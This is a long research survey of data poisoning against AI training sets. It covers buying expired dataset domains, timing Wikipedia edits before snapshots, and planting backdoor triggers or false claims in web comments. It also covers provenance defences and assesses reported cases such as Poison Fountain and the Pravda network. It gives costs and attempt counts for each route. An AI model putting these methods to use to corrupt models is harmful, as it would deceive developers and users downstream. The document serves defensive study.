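Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the images would be expensive and distributing them might infringe copyright. Users download the images from those addresses, perhaps years later, and by then some addresses return something else. In split-view poisoning, an attacker exploits this difference between what the maintainer collected and what a later user downloads.

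Domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them, and anyone can then buy them. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. The table gives results for five of the datasets, and its last two columns are minimum figures.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
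|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for $60 a year. Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

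To count downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error each time. They counted a visitor as downloading the dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on those domains and at least half of its requests to the domains were for addresses in the dataset. They recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

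They also tested whether so few images could affect a model. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) for each of 20 attacks, all on domains that an attacker could have bought cheaply. A model trained on the result mislabeled six of ten target images, and a safety filter that relied on the model flagged nine of ten harmless images as unsafe. The attacks did not require changing any captions.

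Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none. In CC-3M, only one domain had both changed owners and begun to return different images, and its new owner was showing advertisements. The search of LAION-400M is weaker evidence because about 175 million of its images had changed within months of release, and the researchers could inspect only a few thousand of the domains hosting them.

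### Wikipedia edits timed to a snapshot

Developers usually train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia because its rules forbid crawling the live site. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but any vandalism present when a snapshot is made stays in that snapshot permanently. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker times an edit just before the snapshot. When Carlini and colleagues did their study, English Wikipedia's snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month and covered the articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could predict when a given article would be copied, in most cases to within about 30 minutes.

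A malicious edit fails if it comes after the article has been copied or if an editor undoes it first. Let D be the set of articles, eᵢ be 1 if the edit to article i comes in time and 0 otherwise, and qᵢ be the chance that an editor undoes it before the copy. The share of malicious edits that end up in the snapshot is then

(1/|D|) Σ eᵢ (1 − qᵢ)

The researchers estimated q from 18 months of real edits and their reversals. With the best timing, the share was 6.5%.

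The 6.5% figure is better read as the chance that a single well-timed edit gets into the Wikipedia snapshot. At that rate, poisoning 250 articles would take about 3,800 edits, which Wikipedia's editors would probably notice. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance by the US National Security Agency and its partners, instead presents the figure as the share of Wikipedia that attackers could poison. Poisoning that much would require editing every article, and Carlini and colleagues expect that blocks and limits on editing would prevent this.

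However, 6.5% may be too low for a careful attacker. The researchers assumed the worst case for the attacker wherever the copying time was uncertain, and they allowed only one attempt per article. Their data on reversals also covered only edits that were undone. A plausible false claim might stay in an article for months, and then the timing of the edit would hardly matter.

Smaller Wikipedias were often more exposed because their snapshots took less time and were easier to predict. Of 35 other languages, 22 had a higher estimated share than English. The median share was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Datasets in these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English datasets do.

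### Hashes and their cost

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same fingerprint. To prevent split-view poisoning, the maintainer publishes the hash H(x) of each original image x. The user's software calculates H(x′) for the downloaded image x′ and discards the image if the hashes differ. This detects any change made after the maintainer calculated the hash, but not poison that was already in the original.

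The hash check also rejects harmless changes, such as when a website resizes its pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the check would discard the other 1.8 million available images, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can make a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

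The maintainers of six datasets, including CC-3M and LAION-400M, began publishing hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. But hashes have no effect unless users check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face datasets, already had hashes, yet only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

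Reviewers accepted a paper by Carlini and colleagues for a 2024 security conference, but objected that its attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks. They added that the maintainers of LAION-400M had made hash checks optional because many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. There appears to be no later count of how many users turn the checks on.

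### Snapshot timing in 2026

To prevent frontrunning, Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, so that an attacker would not know how long an edit had to last. If editors take time Δ to undo vandalism and the snapshot takes time S, the share of articles this protects is about

1 − Δ/S

With an average Δ of 2.5 hours and a 24-hour snapshot, that is about 90%. Wikipedia could instead hold each snapshot back and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day rather than five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. The snapshot would be slightly older and require some extra work. Neither method stops a subtle edit that no editor recognises as malicious, and an attacker with many accounts could keep restoring removed edits.

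Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the vulnerability when they learned of it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has since rebuilt the system that makes the copies, but apparently for other reasons. *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), a task on the public tracker Wikimedia Phabricator, gives guaranteed service levels as a reason for the change. The foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page now directs users to the new exports and mentions neither a random order nor a delay for review.

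The Wikimedia Foundation still makes its database dumps on predictable dates, now once a month on the 1st, according to a reply to The Anome's bug report, *SQL metadata files problem*. But the 6.5% estimate depended on a slow pass through the articles in a known order. The new exports use a table of current revisions that is refreshed daily, according to another task on Wikimedia Phabricator. Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement for the new system.

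Developers can also avoid the public schedule by buying snapshots from Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service. The customer controls the schedule, so an outsider would find it hard to predict. The service also offers a stream of every change as it happens, which would include vandalism but also the edits that undo it.

### From a web comment to a training document

Neither defence works for a general web crawl, which has no trusted original to hash and no editors to review changes. Crawls also supply far more training text than Wikipedia. In Dolma 3, an open corpus used to train the Olmo language models, Common Crawl accounts for 97% of the available documents and Wikipedia for 0.067%.

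Graf and colleagues call their method for estimating the inclusion probability HalfLife. Each of its three factors is conditional on the steps before it:

P(included) = P(page accepts text from strangers) × P(crawler and text extraction capture the text) × P(page passes the filters)

For the first factor, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced real comments in saved copies of such pages with poisoned question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the software that Dolma 3's developers used to extract plain text, and 71.9% of the planted comments remained.

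For the third factor, they ran the pages through Dolma 3's rule-based, language and quality filters. The table shows how the probability shrinks at each step.

| Step | Share that passes | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
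| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages, so the estimate is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

The filters accept or reject whole pages, and a short comment seldom changes the result. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than poisoned ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the revised comments did not survive significantly more often. Most of the loss therefore comes from pages that the filters would have dropped anyway. Filtering out duplicate pages made no difference either, although a filter for repeated passages might remove a comment posted in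 many places.

### How many attempts an attacker would need

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker who wants n poisoned documents in the corpus has to try about n/p pages. Souly and colleagues' attack uses 250 documents, which would require trying about 186,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated posting.

Of the 186,000 pages, only about 6,300 would have a comment section, and an attacker could skip the rest. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, had a form that worked without an account. If the attacker could use only pages with such forms, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%, and the number of pages would rise to roughly 820,000. Spam filters and human moderators would raise the number further, but saved pages can't show by how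 much.

A larger problem is that these comments are much shorter than the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment. At about four tokens for every three words, a 37.5-word comment has 50 tokens, compared with about 1,680 for one of their documents. No experiment has settled whether the amount of poisoned text matters rather than the number of documents. If it does, the attacker would need 8,400 surviving comments to match the experiment's 420,000 tokens, and would have to try more than 6 million pages, about 210,000 of them with comment sections.

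HalfLife also assumes that the crawler visits the page after the attacker has posted there. Graf and colleagues sampled pages that Common Crawl had already captured, but each crawl covers only part of the web. Common Crawl was missing 63% of 1,000 addresses fetched by *Data Scout* (2026), a crawler for specialised subjects. The missing addresses were mostly individual pages on sites that Common Crawl did visit. Filters cannot recover pages that the crawler never fetched (Paris et al., 2026, *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*), and this applies to poisoned pages as much as to clean ones.

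An attacker would not have to choose high-quality sites to get planted text crawled. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) compared 5.7 million sites and found almost no correlation (−0.08) between the quality of a site's text and how fully Common Crawl had covered it.

### What was observed and what remains unknown

HalfLife uses real comment sections and real filters. Graf and colleagues also posted comments on private copies of WordPress, the most common platform in their sample, and confirmed that the text appeared in the saved page and in the extracted text. They did not follow a comment from a live site into a published corpus. The closest observation is in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which traced pages from a tool that feeds nonsense to crawlers and found one of 36 captured pages in FineWeb, a public corpus. One page is too few for a reliable rate, but it shows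 that unwanted text can pass through every step.

Dolma 3's pipeline is public, so outsiders can test it. Graf and colleagues note that commercial developers' crawlers may visit different pages, or visit them more or less often, and that other filters may give other results. Outsiders generally don't know whether a company removes comments, how strict its quality threshold is, or whether it repeats some sources during training. Any of these could change the estimate substantially. If the extraction software dropped all comments, the probability would be zero. If a developer kept pages in every language, it could more than double, because the English filters remove about 60% of the pages that reach them.

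The researchers suggest that extraction software in such pipelines could separate comments from the main text, so that developers could drop them or filter them more strictly. They also suggest that developers could give less weight to pages that anyone can write on, or compare successive crawls and treat newly added comments as suspicious. They have not tested how much poison these measures would stop or how much useful discussion the measures would remove.

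### Why advertisements fail as a route

Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in over a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages. Such advertisements might otherwise be an easier way to place text on other people's sites, since advertising networks sell space on many pages at once. In 93% of the slots, the saved page contained only an empty placeholder, because the browser fetches the advertisement when a reader opens the page, and Common Crawl saves pages without running their scripts.

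The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts. In 76% of the slots, the advertisement appeared inside a separate frame whose contents the surrounding page cannot read. Another 6% had text in the page itself, but it was automatic suggestions from Google and stray code, none of it written by advertisers. The capture probability in the HalfLife product is therefore effectively zero, however many advertisements an attacker buys. The study left out sponsored articles and other advertising that the site owner places directly. These are part of the page's ordinary text, but an attacker would need each owner's agreement to place them.

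### Poison that survives rewriting

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in better prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects four kinds of poison from Zhang and colleagues' experiments. They planted each kind in more than 250 pages that had passed the filters, then used GPT-4o mini to paraphrase the pages paragraph by paragraph.

| Planted text | What the researchers looked for | Share that survived |
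|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Copied prompt after a trigger | The copied text | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company is better than its rival | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the text that looked out of place but kept most of the meaningful text. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, an attacker would need about 80 times as many attempts to plant the gibberish backdoor, but only about 1.5 times as many to spread the claim about companies. A developer who also kept the original pages would lose this protection.

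Without the trigger, planted harmful answers no longer act as a backdoor, although they could still make the model less safe in general. The artificial trigger probably disappeared because it had no meaning to preserve. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger, an ordinary company name, might survive more often, but nobody appears to have tested such triggers.

Rewriting also doesn't show what a model learns from the surviving text. In Graf and colleagues' training experiments, the preference for one company largely faded from the bigger models after clean fine-tuning. The type of poison most likely to get through the pipeline may therefore not last longest in the model.

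### Provenance records and signatures

A provenance record records where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. A digital signature on a file shows who approved it and makes any later change detectable. The NSA and its partners advise developers to use both, and to keep the provenance records in a signed log that allows additions but no deletions. They also recommend content credentials, which are signed details about the creator and later edits of a picture or other file, attached to the file itself.

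These tools work best when someone trustworthy has checked the data. A company that buys a fine-tuning dataset can verify that it received the version the supplier signed. A developer who crawls the web can record each page's address and capture date and sign the archive, which would reveal tampering after the crawl. But the signature would also cover any malicious comment that was already on a page when the developer crawled it.

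The NSA guidance acknowledges that crawled data have no curated original to compare with. It suggests relying on agreement between sources, such as accepting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. This would make an attack harder, but it would also discard accurate information that only a few sites publish, and an attacker could fake agreement by posting the same claim widely. The guidance advises organisations that lack the resources to check crawled data not to use them "until some sort of trust infrastructure can be implemented".

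The guidance also recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poison so that the model "forgets" it. A few months later, Souly and colleagues' results suggested that dilution alone provides little protection.

Provenance records are still useful after a developer finds a poisoned page, because they can show what else came from the same site or entered the corpus in the same week, and which models trained on it.

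Governments recommend these measures, but there is less evidence that developers use them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists training data among the components of the AI supply chain that organisations need to secure. Agencies from seven other countries took part in the March revision of that guidance (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The clearest evidence of adoption is still that six image datasets began publishing hashes, which users can ignore. There appears to be no public count of how many large language model developers sign their training data or keep provenance records for each document.

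## Cases reported from deployed systems

Planted text can pass from a web page into a training set, but that does not show that anyone has poisoned a deployed model. A case counts as confirmed here only if someone planted the content to influence a model, the model trained on it, and the content changed the model. The last condition is the hardest to prove. A model that repeats a planted claim may have learned it elsewhere or found it through a web search while answering, so an investigator has to show that a model trained without the content would behave differently.

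On the public evidence, none of the cases in the table meets all three tests.

| Case | Planted to influence a model? | In a model's training data? | Changed the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes, software that traps crawlers in generated pages | Planted deliberately, but mainly to waste crawlers' time | One page in FineWeb, a public training set | Not tested |
| Poison Fountain, a service that feeds faulty text and code to crawlers | Yes | In a web archive, but not shown in a training set | Not tested |
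| The Pravda network of pro-Russian websites | Suspected | Likely, but not shown | Not shown |
| A journalist's false web page | Yes | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Nightshade, software that alters images | Yes | Not documented | Only in laboratory tests |
| Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, 2016 | Yes, according to Microsoft | Unclear | Unclear |
| Altered ransomware files, 2020 | Probably | Probably | Unclear |

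### Crawler traps and Poison Fountain

Some website owners who object to companies collecting their pages for training serve generated pages to the crawlers. A crawler trap answers each request with a page full of links to more generated pages, so the crawler continues until it reaches its own limit. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, offers its customers a similar maze of realistic but irrelevant pages. Schneier's *AI Data Poisoning* describes this maze as a way to waste a crawler's computing resources. Poison Fountain, released in December 2025, is openly meant to damage models. It generates text and code that look normal but contain errors, which participating websites serve to crawlers.

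*Anti-AI in the Wild*, a November 2026 study by researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, investigated how far this material gets. The researchers collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that described some action against AI, of which only 151 concerned data poisoning. From the discussions they identified eight public sites that served generated content, then checked every page that Common Crawl had archived from those sites between January and June 2026.

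The archive contained 564 distinct documents generated by three of the eight: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from a trap built by a blogger, and 14 from Poison Fountain. The true total is probably higher. The researchers left out another 4,353 documents in Common Crawl, from two sites run by the developer of another trap, because no post in their data had disclosed the sites.

All three sites in the count belong to the tools' own developers. The researchers found one independent site that used Poison Fountain, and Common Crawl had no record of it. The developer wrote more than half of the posts in the Reddit community about the service. This suggests a small campaign, although the data would not include website owners who use the service without saying so.

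The researchers also searched FineWeb, which uses crawls up to June 2025. Poison Fountain did not exist yet, so only Nepenthes, of the three sites, could appear in it. In more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two crawls, they found one of the 36 captured Nepenthes pages, with a timestamp that matched the archived copy to the second. This is about what would be expected from their filtering tests, in which FineWeb's filters accepted 3% of the archived Nepenthes pages.

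### Faulty code that passes the filters

In August 2026 the CISPA researchers collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and checked a sample of 322 by hand. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the text samples. The most common defect was broken logic. Other samples misused real programming functions, called nonexistent ones, or stated false facts.

They then ran the code through the public curation pipeline for StarCoder2, a model that writes code. The pipeline checks whether code is well formed, and nearly all of the Poison Fountain code was. It accepted 93.6% of the Poison Fountain samples, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of the accepted samples that were checked for defects, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering.

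The 93.6% figure applies only if someone uploads Poison Fountain's code to a public repository, because StarCoder2's developers took their code from repositories and Poison Fountain serves its code to web crawlers. The researchers found another tool that uploads code to public repositories automatically, but they did not measure how much of its output reaches a training set.

Results for text varied widely between pipelines:

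| Pipeline | Poison Fountain text accepted | Nepenthes pages accepted | Unfiltered Common Crawl pages accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 5.6–6.7% | 8.7% |
| C4 | 50.8% | 3.6% | 15.3% |
| DCLM | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain text passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than ordinary pages did, partly because it is in English, while only 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were. Most of the Poison Fountain text that was rejected failed a formatting rule that genuine technical documentation fails even more often, and none of the pipelines rejected it for being wrong.

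Formatting also affected how many crawler-trap pages survived FineWeb's pipeline. When the researchers rebuilt the blogger's trap with their own text, a trivial formatting change raised the share of surviving pages from 16.4% to 91.9%. DCLM's pipeline, which includes a trained quality classifier, rejected the pages in both formats. But the classifier is not a general solution, because it scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain text above its acceptance threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages.

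Language models judged the defects unreliably. The researchers gave six models the same written criteria as the human checkers and measured agreement with a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The human checkers scored 0.92 among themselves, while the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 when compared with them. A developer who used such a model to screen code would probably miss many errors or discard a lot of sound code.

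The researchers did not train a model on any of this material, so its effect is unknown. The 564 archived documents outnumber the 250 in Souly and colleagues' backdoor attack, but those 250 all trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger. Errors scattered across unrelated subjects do not reinforce one another like this, so at this scale they seem more likely to have no noticeable effect than to produce a particular behaviour.

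Poison Fountain generates a new text for each request, so a developer who finds one poisoned page cannot find the others by searching for copies.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attack on deployed chatbots involves the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimates that it publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article by the group's researchers in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes sites with no search function, faulty scrolling and obvious mistranslations. The researchers infer from these flaws that people are not the main audience, and they explain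 the network as "LLM grooming", the mass production of false claims to influence language models.

This is indirect evidence of intent, since careless automation would also produce bad websites. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) also cite a speech in which John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The speech shows that propagandists have considered the idea. It is weaker evidence about the network itself, which VIGINUM traced to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*.

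Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%. These percentages are consistent with 450 answers, or three per claim from each chatbot.

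Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute both the size of the problem and its cause. They object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, chose obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test, they asked four chatbots 13 questions in Britain and Switzerland, asking each question four times in each country. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

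The chatbots cited Pravda when answering questions about obscure details that mainstream media had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues call such gaps "data voids" and think the chatbots cited Pravda because they found little else. They argue that a network trying to exploit these gaps would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda republishes pro-Kremlin material of every kind. But they acknowledge that they cannot rule out deliberate targeting. A network publishing millions of articles would also fill many gaps without aiming at them. The study asked only thirteen questions, though it repeated them many times, so it provides little basis for estimating a general rate.

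Other audits have produced very different figures, largely because they asked different questions and counted different things. GDI, an organisation that studies disinformation, deliberately chose subjects with little mainstream coverage for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). A study by the British think tank Demos, summarised in lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, used 50 claims from a different Russian organisation under EU sanctions. The German broadcaster NDR asked 30 questions, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*.

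| Audit | What the questions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims spread by Pravda | 33.5% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Mostly obscure claims spread by Pravda | 5% supported the claim and 8% cited Pravda |
| NDR | 30 questions | Chatbots cited Pravda on two of them |
| GDI | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites |
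| Demos | 50 claims from another sanctioned organisation | 16.6% could help spread the propaganda and 52% rejected the claim |

### An accusation of poisoning in Latvia

Before Latvia's 2026 election, Jānis Sārts, the head of a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, said that someone had most likely deliberately poisoned language models in connection with the election, according to bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается на* (2026). His centre had asked several models more than 50 questions. It found Russian propaganda in about 40% of the answers in Russian but very little in those in Latvian. A similar test in another country did not produce this result, which suggested to him that Latvia was a target.

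*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), the centre's full study, was published after the election and analysed 18,263 answers about it from four AI search assistants. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. In a comparison with Sweden's election, the figure for answers in Russian was 20.9%. The problem was therefore not confined to Latvia, contrary to what the earlier test had suggested, and the study points to a different cause.

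Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports that the Pravda network supplied only 44 of the 4,531 citations to hostile sources. The assistants cited openly Russian sources, such as the foreign ministry and the state news service Sputnik, far more often. Exposure did not rise as the election approached. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the differences came mainly from how the assistants find sources, not from a coordinated attack.

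The study provides strong evidence about citations but little about training data. A model that had learned propaganda months earlier would not necessarily repeat it more often as an election approached, and it could repeat a claim without citing a source. The study makes the accusation of poisoning much less convincing, but it does not rule out some influence through training.

### Why live search hides the effect of training

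A page that a chatbot finds through live search can influence its answer without any training, so planting the page is not in itself data poisoning. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* includes a journalist's account of publishing an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. Despite the article's title, the short delay suggests live search, because developers do not normally retrain and release a chatbot within a day of collecting a new page.

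Search probably explains much of the Pravda evidence too. Seven of the ten chatbots that NewsGuard tested cited particular Pravda articles, and Sadeghi and Blachez write that the network is infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve. A citation shows that the chatbot found the page, but not whether its model had already learned the claim. The American Sunlight Project's later report, *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, estimates that chatbots give people in the EU at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. This figure comes from a chain of rough estimates, and it counts exposure from any cause, so it doesn't show whether the models had learned the claims either.

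Even with search switched off, a model that repeats a claim found on Pravda could have learned it from the original article rather than Pravda's copy. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that Pravda produces no original content and instead collects material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Methods for tracing a behaviour to its training data might rank a Pravda copy highly, but deleting every Pravda page could still leave the model's answer unchanged.

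Some of the Pravda network's text has very probably entered training sets. If the chance of inclusion were only 0.13%, the figure Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, about 4,700 of the network's 3.6 million articles a year would be included. Its claims can also enter training sets through other sites that cite it. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (DFRLab, 2025) reports links to Pravda sites among Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that users attach to misleading posts on X. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of models trained with and without this material.

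### Nightshade and the older cases

Artists use Nightshade to resist having image generators trained on their work. The software changes a picture in ways people can hardly see, so that a model trained on enough such pictures associates a word with the wrong kind of image. *Anti-AI in the Wild* cites tests in which fewer than 100 altered images corrupted how the image generator Stable Diffusion XL responded to a prompt. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the five days after its release.

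Download counts do not measure how many altered pictures artists posted or how many reached a training set. Researchers have found that protections of this kind weaken when developers adapt their training or process the images first. The CISPA group found 14 Reddit posts in which users described either tools for removing such alterations or training tests in which the alterations had failed. There appears to be no documented case of anyone tracing a fault in a released image model to Nightshade.

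Tay is the oldest case in the table and the one writers on poisoning cite most readily. Microsoft launched the chatbot on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it posted a stream of offensive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users. But users could also get Tay to repeat what they typed, which requires no learning. No public record shows how many of the offensive messages came from changes to the model, so Tay is weaker evidence of poisoning than its reputation suggests.

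The ransomware case concerns the data that security companies use to recognise malicious software. In 2020, analysts at McAfee noticed a sudden rise in reports of one family of ransomware, according to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Someone had submitted many altered versions of the same file to a service where companies share samples. Several security products labelled these versions as ransomware, although many of the versions did not work. Those labels could mislead a detector trained on them. However, the public account includes no comparison with a detector trained without the altered files, and such a detector might also have labelled them as ransomware.

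Reports of "poisoned" models sometimes describe a different attack, in which someone puts malicious code in a model file and uploads the file to a public repository. When a victim opens the file, the code runs and attacks the victim's computer. This attack does not depend on what the model learned.

### What developers and governments disclose

Developers are best placed to confirm a case because they have both the model and the training data, but they publish little about looking for poison. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) gives the clearest account. It describes how the developers of TildeOpen, a language model for European languages, removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered other Russian-language pages by topic. They believe they were the first to use such an approach in training a language model, although other developers may do so without disclosing it.

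Blocking known sites takes little effort and doesn't depend on how the text is written, so it would stop even fluent propaganda. But someone has to identify the network first, and blocking its sites doesn't stop copies published elsewhere. Topic filters can also catch propaganda on other sites, but they can remove legitimate writing too. The TildeOpen developers judged that risk acceptable for Russian because most Russian-language web pages come from Russia, where the law restricts what people can publish.

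Larger developers have said more about monitoring influence operations than about screening training data. In response to the Demos study, OpenAI said it has teams working to limit unreliable sources and covert influence operations, and Anthropic said it has a team for foreign influence operations, according to lasi.lv. OpenAI also objected that Demos had tested a model that OpenAI no longer used and that had been available only to software developers, not in ChatGPT. Neither company said in its reply how many suspicious documents it had removed from its training data.

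Official guidance concentrates on prevention. The 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends provenance records and quality controls, according to ExecutiveGov. The CISPA results suggest that provenance records would do more against Poison Fountain than quality controls, at least if those controls are the filters that developers now use. A public list of sites that serve poison could help in the same way as a list of propaganda sites. Reddit users had disclosed all three sites in the CISPA count.

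### What the lack of confirmed cases can show

A successful attack becomes a confirmed case only if someone notices the behaviour, suspects poisoning, finds the responsible documents, shows that they changed the model and publishes the result. A developer who finds poison may, for example, delete it without reporting it.

Suppose that each attack has a chance c of becoming a confirmed public case, independently of the others. If there have been n attacks, the chance that none of them has been confirmed is

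(1 − c)ⁿ

If c, the chance that an attack becomes a confirmed case, is 1%, there is an 82% chance that 20 attacks would produce no confirmed cases and a 13% chance that 200 would produce none. If c is 0.1%, the chance for 200 attacks is 82%. Nobody knows c, but it is probably small because confirming an attack takes several steps. A lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare.

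The absence of confirmed cases slightly favours a low number of attacks. With no attacks, the chance of having no confirmed case is 100%, and that chance falls as the number of attacks rises. An argument that attacks are common needs other evidence, such as many planted documents in real training sets.

Souly and colleagues did not post the poisoned documents from their laboratory experiment online, and the experiment does not show that anyone has carried out an attack that way. ExecutiveGov, however, writes that an attacker needs only to post 250 documents online to plant a backdoor in a model of any size.

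Attackers may also have little reason to poison training data when live search is easier to exploit. The journalist with the invented ranking influenced chatbots within a day and could check the result himself. Someone who poisons a pretraining corpus may wait months for the next model and never learn whether the text passed the filters. The delay matters less to an attacker who wants a hidden backdoor, because a page found by search cannot create one.

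## Where laboratory conditions and deployment differ

Without a confirmed case, estimates of the danger to deployed models have to come from laboratory experiments. In the table, "too alarming" means the experiments probably overstate the danger, and "too reassuring" means they understate it.

| Item | In the experiments | In deployment | Laboratory results are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size and tokens per parameter | Up to 13 billion parameters, with roughly 10 to 170 tokens for each | Corpora above 10 trillion tokens, ratio often unknown | Unclear |
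| Curation before training | Researchers insert the poison directly | Most text planted on the web never reaches the training set | Too alarming for web attacks, but not for a dataset supplier |
| Post-training | None, or a short version | Longer and more varied | Probably too alarming |
| Attacker's knowledge | Image attackers often have the victim's network, while text attackers need little | Model unknown, but some filters are public | Too alarming for images, perhaps too reassuring for text |
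| Behaviour planted | One simple output or preference | Possibly something that adapts to the situation | Too alarming about attacks, too reassuring about detection |
| How success is scored | Exact triggers, many tries or small shifts in probability | Harm to actual users | Unclear |
| What the defender knows | Often the planted behaviour, and that an attack took place | Usually neither | Too reassuring |

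At the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used, a model with 500 billion parameters would train on 10 trillion tokens. A smaller model trained on the same corpus would have more clean text per parameter. No experiment has varied model size and the amount of clean text separately over a wide enough range to show how each affects how well the poison works.

Souly and colleagues write in their ethics statement that they have not demonstrated a complete attack, because they have not shown that their backdoors persist through realistic post-training. The table includes the word "probably" because, in agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, clean post-training made one backdoor easier to use rather than removing it.

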